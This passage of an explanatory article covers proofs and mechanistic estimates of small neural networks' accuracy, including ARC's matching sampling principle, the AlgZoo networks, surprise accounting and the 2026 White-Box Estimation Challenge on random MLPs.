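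The three-number proof would save more computation on longer lists. With ten numbers there are 64^10 inputs, or about 10^18, so trying them all is impractical. By Gross and colleagues' formula, the computation needed for the proof grows only with the square of the list's length, so ten numbers would take about six times as much as four. However, the argument about weighted averages relies on the transformer having a single attention layer and nothing else, so it doesn't carry over directly to a language model.

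### Small errors that add up

A transformer calculates its attention scores by multiplying several tables of weights. In these transformers, the product is very close to a single pattern, in which attention rises with the size of the number, and which is about 600 times as strong as the next pattern. Simplifying each table before multiplying would therefore seem safe, and it would make the proof shorter.

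When Gross and colleagues tried this, the guarantee became useless. Simplifying a table introduces a small error, and the proof has to cover the case where the errors in different tables reinforce one another as much as possible. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

For example, suppose a calculation adds 100 terms, each off by 0.01 in a random direction. The total is typically off by about 0.1, but in the worst case it is off by 1, ten times as much. If the result feeds into another calculation of the same kind, the worst case can be 100 times the typical error. After four such calculations in a row it can be 10,000 times, and large language models have dozens of layers.

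A better explanation may not solve this problem. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short description explains why small errors don't build up in a network. The errors cancel because nothing aligns them, but a proof can't simply assume that nothing does. They suggest that future work might settle for guarantees about the typical case.

### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center, which funded Gross and colleagues' project, has taken this approach. It is looking for mechanistic estimates, which deduce a network's average behaviour from its weights without generalising from sampled runs. A proof must treat unexplained errors as if they all pushed in the same direction, while a mechanistic estimate can treat them as unrelated unless there is a known reason for them to line up. However, the estimate might be too high, whereas Gross and colleagues' guarantees can never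 exceed the true accuracy.

The centre's main interest is in failures too rare for tests to find. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a detector that labels a model's output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Suppose that each condition holds for one input in a million, and that we know from the structure of the model that the three are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

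10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Random testing would need about 10^18 runs to find a single case. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million runs, or perhaps 300 million for reasonable precision.

This estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If the same unusual inputs trigger all three, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher. The 3 million runs might not reveal the mistake, because they would contain only about three catastrophes on average, and anyone who measured each condition on separate inputs wouldn't see them coincide. The explanation of the model's structure therefore has to be right about how the conditions are related.

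The centre has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but another of its examples makes the idea clearer. Suppose a network takes n bits as input, and a rough analysis of its weights suggests that its average output is 0. We then run it on 100 inputs and get 1 every time. Based on sampling, we would estimate the average to be about 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2^n, because the 100 results count only for the inputs tested, and the estimate for the others stays at 0. The mechanistic estimate could be 1 only if we had an explanation of why the network always outputs 1.

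### The matching sampling principle

The centre conjectures that an estimator this cautious can do at least as well as ordinary testing if it has the right explanation. Ordinary testing runs a network M on 1/ε² random inputs and averages the outputs, which gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the network's output. For example, if the output is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the variance is 0.25. With ε = 0.01, testing takes 10,000 runs and is typically off by about 0.005.

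According to the matching sampling principle, every architecture has a mechanistic estimator, G, that can do at least as well as sampling in about the same time. G receives the weights θ and an explanation π that is not much longer than the weights.

As it stands, this has a loophole, because π could simply state the answer. The centre closes it by giving the network a second input, c, chosen at random. The estimator has to work out the network's average output for whichever c comes up, and π is too short to list an answer for every c. The full requirement is

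E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))],

where E_c and E_x are averages over random c and x, and Var_x is the variance over x. The left side is the estimator's average squared error, and the right side is the average squared error of sampling.

The centre believes this because any gap between a rough estimate and the truth must come from structure or from chance. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits is expected to output 1 half the time but does so 49% of the time. About 10,000 samples would be enough to notice the difference. Perhaps the circuit ignores all but the first ten bits, and by chance 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those bits give 1. The explanation then only needs to identify those ten bits, and the estimator can check the 1,024 cases itself.

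In a case like this, a mechanistic estimator with only enough time for 512 runs can't do much better than sampling, so the principle is only that mechanistic estimation can match sampling. The centre hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do far better on trained networks, which have more structure to use.

An explanation is no help if nobody can find it, so the centre has a second version of the principle, in which a program builds the explanation while the network trains. This would take about as much computation as the training itself, roughly doubling developers' costs. Both versions are still conjectures.

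### A network with ten parameters

Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The most closely studied ones read a list of numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution and output the position of the second largest. These networks are recurrent. They read one number at a time and compute their new activity from that number and their previous activity, using the same weights at every step.

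The smallest of these has two units and ten parameters. Its input is only two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so the second largest is the smaller one. It gets about one pair in 13,000 wrong.

After studying it, the researchers wrote a perfect version by hand, which shows how the method works. After the first number, the two units hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀). The difference between these is always x₀, so the next step can subtract x₀ from x₁ and leave the units holding

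ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁).

The network's score for the first position is the first of these minus the second, which equals x₁ − x₀. Its score for the second position is x₀ − x₁, so the first position scores higher exactly when x₀ is smaller than x₁.

The trained network has slightly different weights. The difference between its two scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on which of six wedge-shaped regions the pair (x₀, x₁) falls in. In four of the regions, comparing a₀ and a₁ is enough to show that the network is always right. In the other two, the network would always be right only if a₀ and a₁ were equal, but they differ by about one part in 2,048 (2^11).

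In those two regions, the network changes its answer along the line a₀x₀ = a₁x₁ when it should change along x₀ = x₁. The angle between the lines is about half of 1/2,048 radians. Random pairs are equally likely to point in every direction, and there is one such sliver in each of the two regions, so the error rate is about

2 × (1/2) × (1/2,048) / 2π ≈ 1/12,900.

This is very close to the measured rate, and it took only a few operations. A random test would need about 1.3 million pairs to measure the rate to within 10%.

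### Surprise accounting

The centre also wants to know whether an explanation is complete. For this it uses surprise accounting, which adds up the coincidences the explanation relies on and any surprise that remains after the explanation. It measures both in bits. A check that could equally well have gone either way counts as one bit, and a coincidence with a probability of 1 in 2,048 counts as 11.

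For the ten-parameter network, the bill is:

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the 10 parameters, and whether 4 of them are above or below 1 in size | 14 |
| Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in each of four regions | 4 |
| a₀ and a₁ nearly equal in each of two regions | 22 |
| Surprise remaining once we have the explanation | about 0 |
| **Total** | **about 40** |

Training selects some networks over others, and this selection can also be measured in bits. Picking the best of 1,024 candidates takes 10 bits of selection, so we shouldn't be surprised if the winner has a property found in only one of every 1,024 candidates. The centre counts an explanation as complete if its total surprise is no greater than the selection from training. It thinks 40 bits of surprise plausibly meets this standard, though it has not measured the selection directly.

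Going through the regions one by one would fail the same test in a deeper network, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth. The bits of surprise would soon outnumber the bits needed to store the weights.

### Where the method stops working

The next network has 32 parameters, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. The researchers used approximate symmetries among the weights to reduce the number of checks. They roughly matched the efficiency of sampling and think they more or less understand the network. They also used what they learned to build a version by hand with 99.99% accuracy.

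They have not managed this with a network of 16 units and 432 parameters, which reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time, but they can explain some of it. One unit holds approximately the largest number before the latest one, or zero if all the earlier numbers were negative. Another holds the amount by which the latest number raised that maximum. After 0.3 and 1.2, for example, the first unit holds 0.3 and the second holds 0.9. Three more units build on these two. One holds the gap between the maximum so far and the latest number. The other two hold the same gap, but each leaves one recent number out of the maximum. This is useful because the second-largest number becomes the maximum when the largest is left out.

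The researchers extended this idea to build a 22-unit network by hand, which is 99% accurate. But they could not match most of the trained network's units to units in the handmade one. Eleven of the trained network's 16 units remain largely unexplained, and most of these have many strong connections. The descriptions of the other five are approximate, and the errors grow as the units become more complex. As with the proofs about the largest number, the researchers could not account for the combined effect of these errors, so they have no good estimate of the trained network's accuracy.

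The centre has set this as a public challenge, and would consider it a major breakthrough if a mechanistic estimate matched sampling on most of the larger networks in AlgZoo. Language models can easily do these tasks, so anyone who hopes to understand a language model completely should expect to understand these networks first. This is a fair objection to the most ambitious claims for reverse engineering, but it counts less against partial explanations, which can correctly predict particular failures without giving the overall accuracy.

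### Estimates for random networks

The centre has had more success with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied networks made of ordinary layers with random weights. They wanted to estimate each particular network's average output over normally distributed inputs, given its weights.

A single unit shows why this is possible. If the input to a ReLU unit follows a standard normal distribution, its average output is exactly

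1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399.

Measuring this average to within about 0.001 by sampling would take roughly 340,000 runs. In a wide network, each unit in the next layer adds up hundreds of such outputs, so its total is also close to normally distributed. The weights determine the mean and variance of that total, and we can repeat the calculation layer by layer.

The totals are not exactly normal, however. Wu and colleagues track the deviations with quantities called cumulants. The first cumulants are the means, the second are the variances and covariances, and the third measure how lopsided the distribution is. For a normal distribution, all cumulants from the third onwards are zero. Tracking more of them gives a more accurate answer but takes more computation.

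For a network of width n and fixed depth, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best method takes time proportional to n/ε², so its advantage grows with the width. The theorem assumes a polynomial activation function and a small enough target error. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method beat sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by more than a hundredfold. The advantage was greater for rarer events.

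The method works because random weights rarely produce complicated dependencies between units, but training can create them. Suppose x and y are each +1 or −1 at random, and a third unit holds their product. Every pair is uncorrelated, so an estimator that tracks only means and covariances would treat all three as independent and estimate that they all equal +1 one time in eight. They actually do so one time in four, because the third is always +1 when the first two are. Tracking third cumulants would capture this dependency, but if a unit held the product of nine such units, capturing the dependency would require tenth cumulants, and a layer of 256 units has about 256^10 of those.

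The centre plans for the explanation π to supply the important high-order information, so that the estimator doesn't have to search for it. The centre reports substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final weights are trained, but it has not fully solved even this case.

### The 2026 contest

Depth is a problem even for random networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that, if they track cumulants up to order K in a network with L hidden layers and width n, the squared error is at most about

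c × (L/n)^K,

where c depends only on K. With K = 3, a network 256 units wide and 32 layers deep would have a limit 512 times as high as one with four layers.

In 2026 the centre opened the problem to the public in a prize contest run with the platform AIcrowd. Entrants submitted programs that received the weights of random networks and had to estimate the average activity of every unit in the final layer within a fixed limit on arithmetic operations. The rules allowed any method, including sampling, but the organisers wrote in Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that they strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

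The first phase used networks 256 wide and 32 deep, and the best entries tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. Many of them used variance reduction, which means choosing the inputs or adjusting the results so that random errors partly cancel. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey of published methods, found that entries based on cumulants and similar quantities could not reduce their error below a certain level. In *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, one team described spending most of its effort on an analytic method that it believed was beating sampling, because it had misread a table. When the team ran plain sampling through the official scorer, sampling beat the analytic method by a factor of 4.4.

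For the second phase, the organisers made the networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep, specifically to help methods based on cumulants. By the conjectured formula with K = 3, this lowers the limit on the error 512-fold. The change worked, at least for one entrant who was in about tenth place in September. 504aldo, in *Everything we tried*, reported beating sampling by a factor of about 200. The squared errors show how much each set of cumulants contributed:

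| What the estimator tracks | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Means and covariances | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Also third cumulants | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Also an approximation to the fourth | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

This estimator approximates the fourth cumulants using a regularity that 504aldo noticed in the numbers, with one constant per layer fitted to eight sample networks. Nobody has worked out why the regularity holds, so the estimator partly relies on a track record, which mechanistic estimates were meant to avoid.

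The leading entries were more accurate and used less computation, but 504aldo did not know how they worked. The September rankings were also provisional, because the final ones depend on running each team's chosen program on new networks.

The networks in the second phase had 16.8 million parameters, almost 40,000 times as many as the AlgZoo network that nobody can explain, so the number of parameters is not the main obstacle. One likely reason the AlgZoo network is harder to explain is that it was trained, and training gives a network structure that an estimator has to find. Another is that it reuses the same weights at every step, which the centre expects to be hard to handle even when the weights are random.

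### Known inputs and unreadable explanations

All these results assume an exactly specified input distribution. Gross and colleagues drew the four numbers uniformly, and Wu and colleagues used normally distributed inputs. Wu and colleagues suggest that someone could also write down the distribution for board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments. Nobody can write down the distribution of photographs or chatbot requests. Researchers could use a generative model instead, but the estimate would then apply to the inputs that model produces.

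A guarantee about average accuracy can also hide poor accuracy on a particular kind of input. In the transformers that find the largest of four numbers, copying becomes unreliable for numbers below about 7. This matters only if all four numbers are that small, which happens in about one uniformly drawn input in 7,000. Someone who used a transformer only for small numbers would encounter the problem on every input. Similarly, the 95.3% guarantee leaves about 790,000 possible inputs uncovered, and a different distribution could consist entirely of those.

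The explanation is more useful than the average here because it shows that small numbers are the weak point. Gross and colleagues can also adapt their proofs to another distribution if someone can specify it, whereas a test score would have to be measured again on inputs from the new distribution.

The centre's explanations may not give people this kind of insight. The centre expects most networks to be too complicated in structure for anyone to understand fully, and imagines explanations in a formal language that could be as long as the network itself and just as hard to read. An algorithm would use these explanations to produce the estimates.

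This doesn't matter much for a proof. People can trust the 95.3% guarantee without following 34 million operations, because they can read the argument that the program never overstates the accuracy. A mechanistic estimate has no such guarantee, so a wrong explanation can make it wrong. The centre doesn't require its estimator to check explanations for accuracy. It argues that a theorem limiting the average error over many training runs would be enough, but so far such theorems cover random networks and similar problems, not fully trained networks.

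Without such a theorem, researchers can compare the estimates with sampling results for events common enough to count. If the estimates keep matching, that is evidence that the method works, but of the same kind as any other test record. This evidence is weakest for estimates of events with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, which no test can check.
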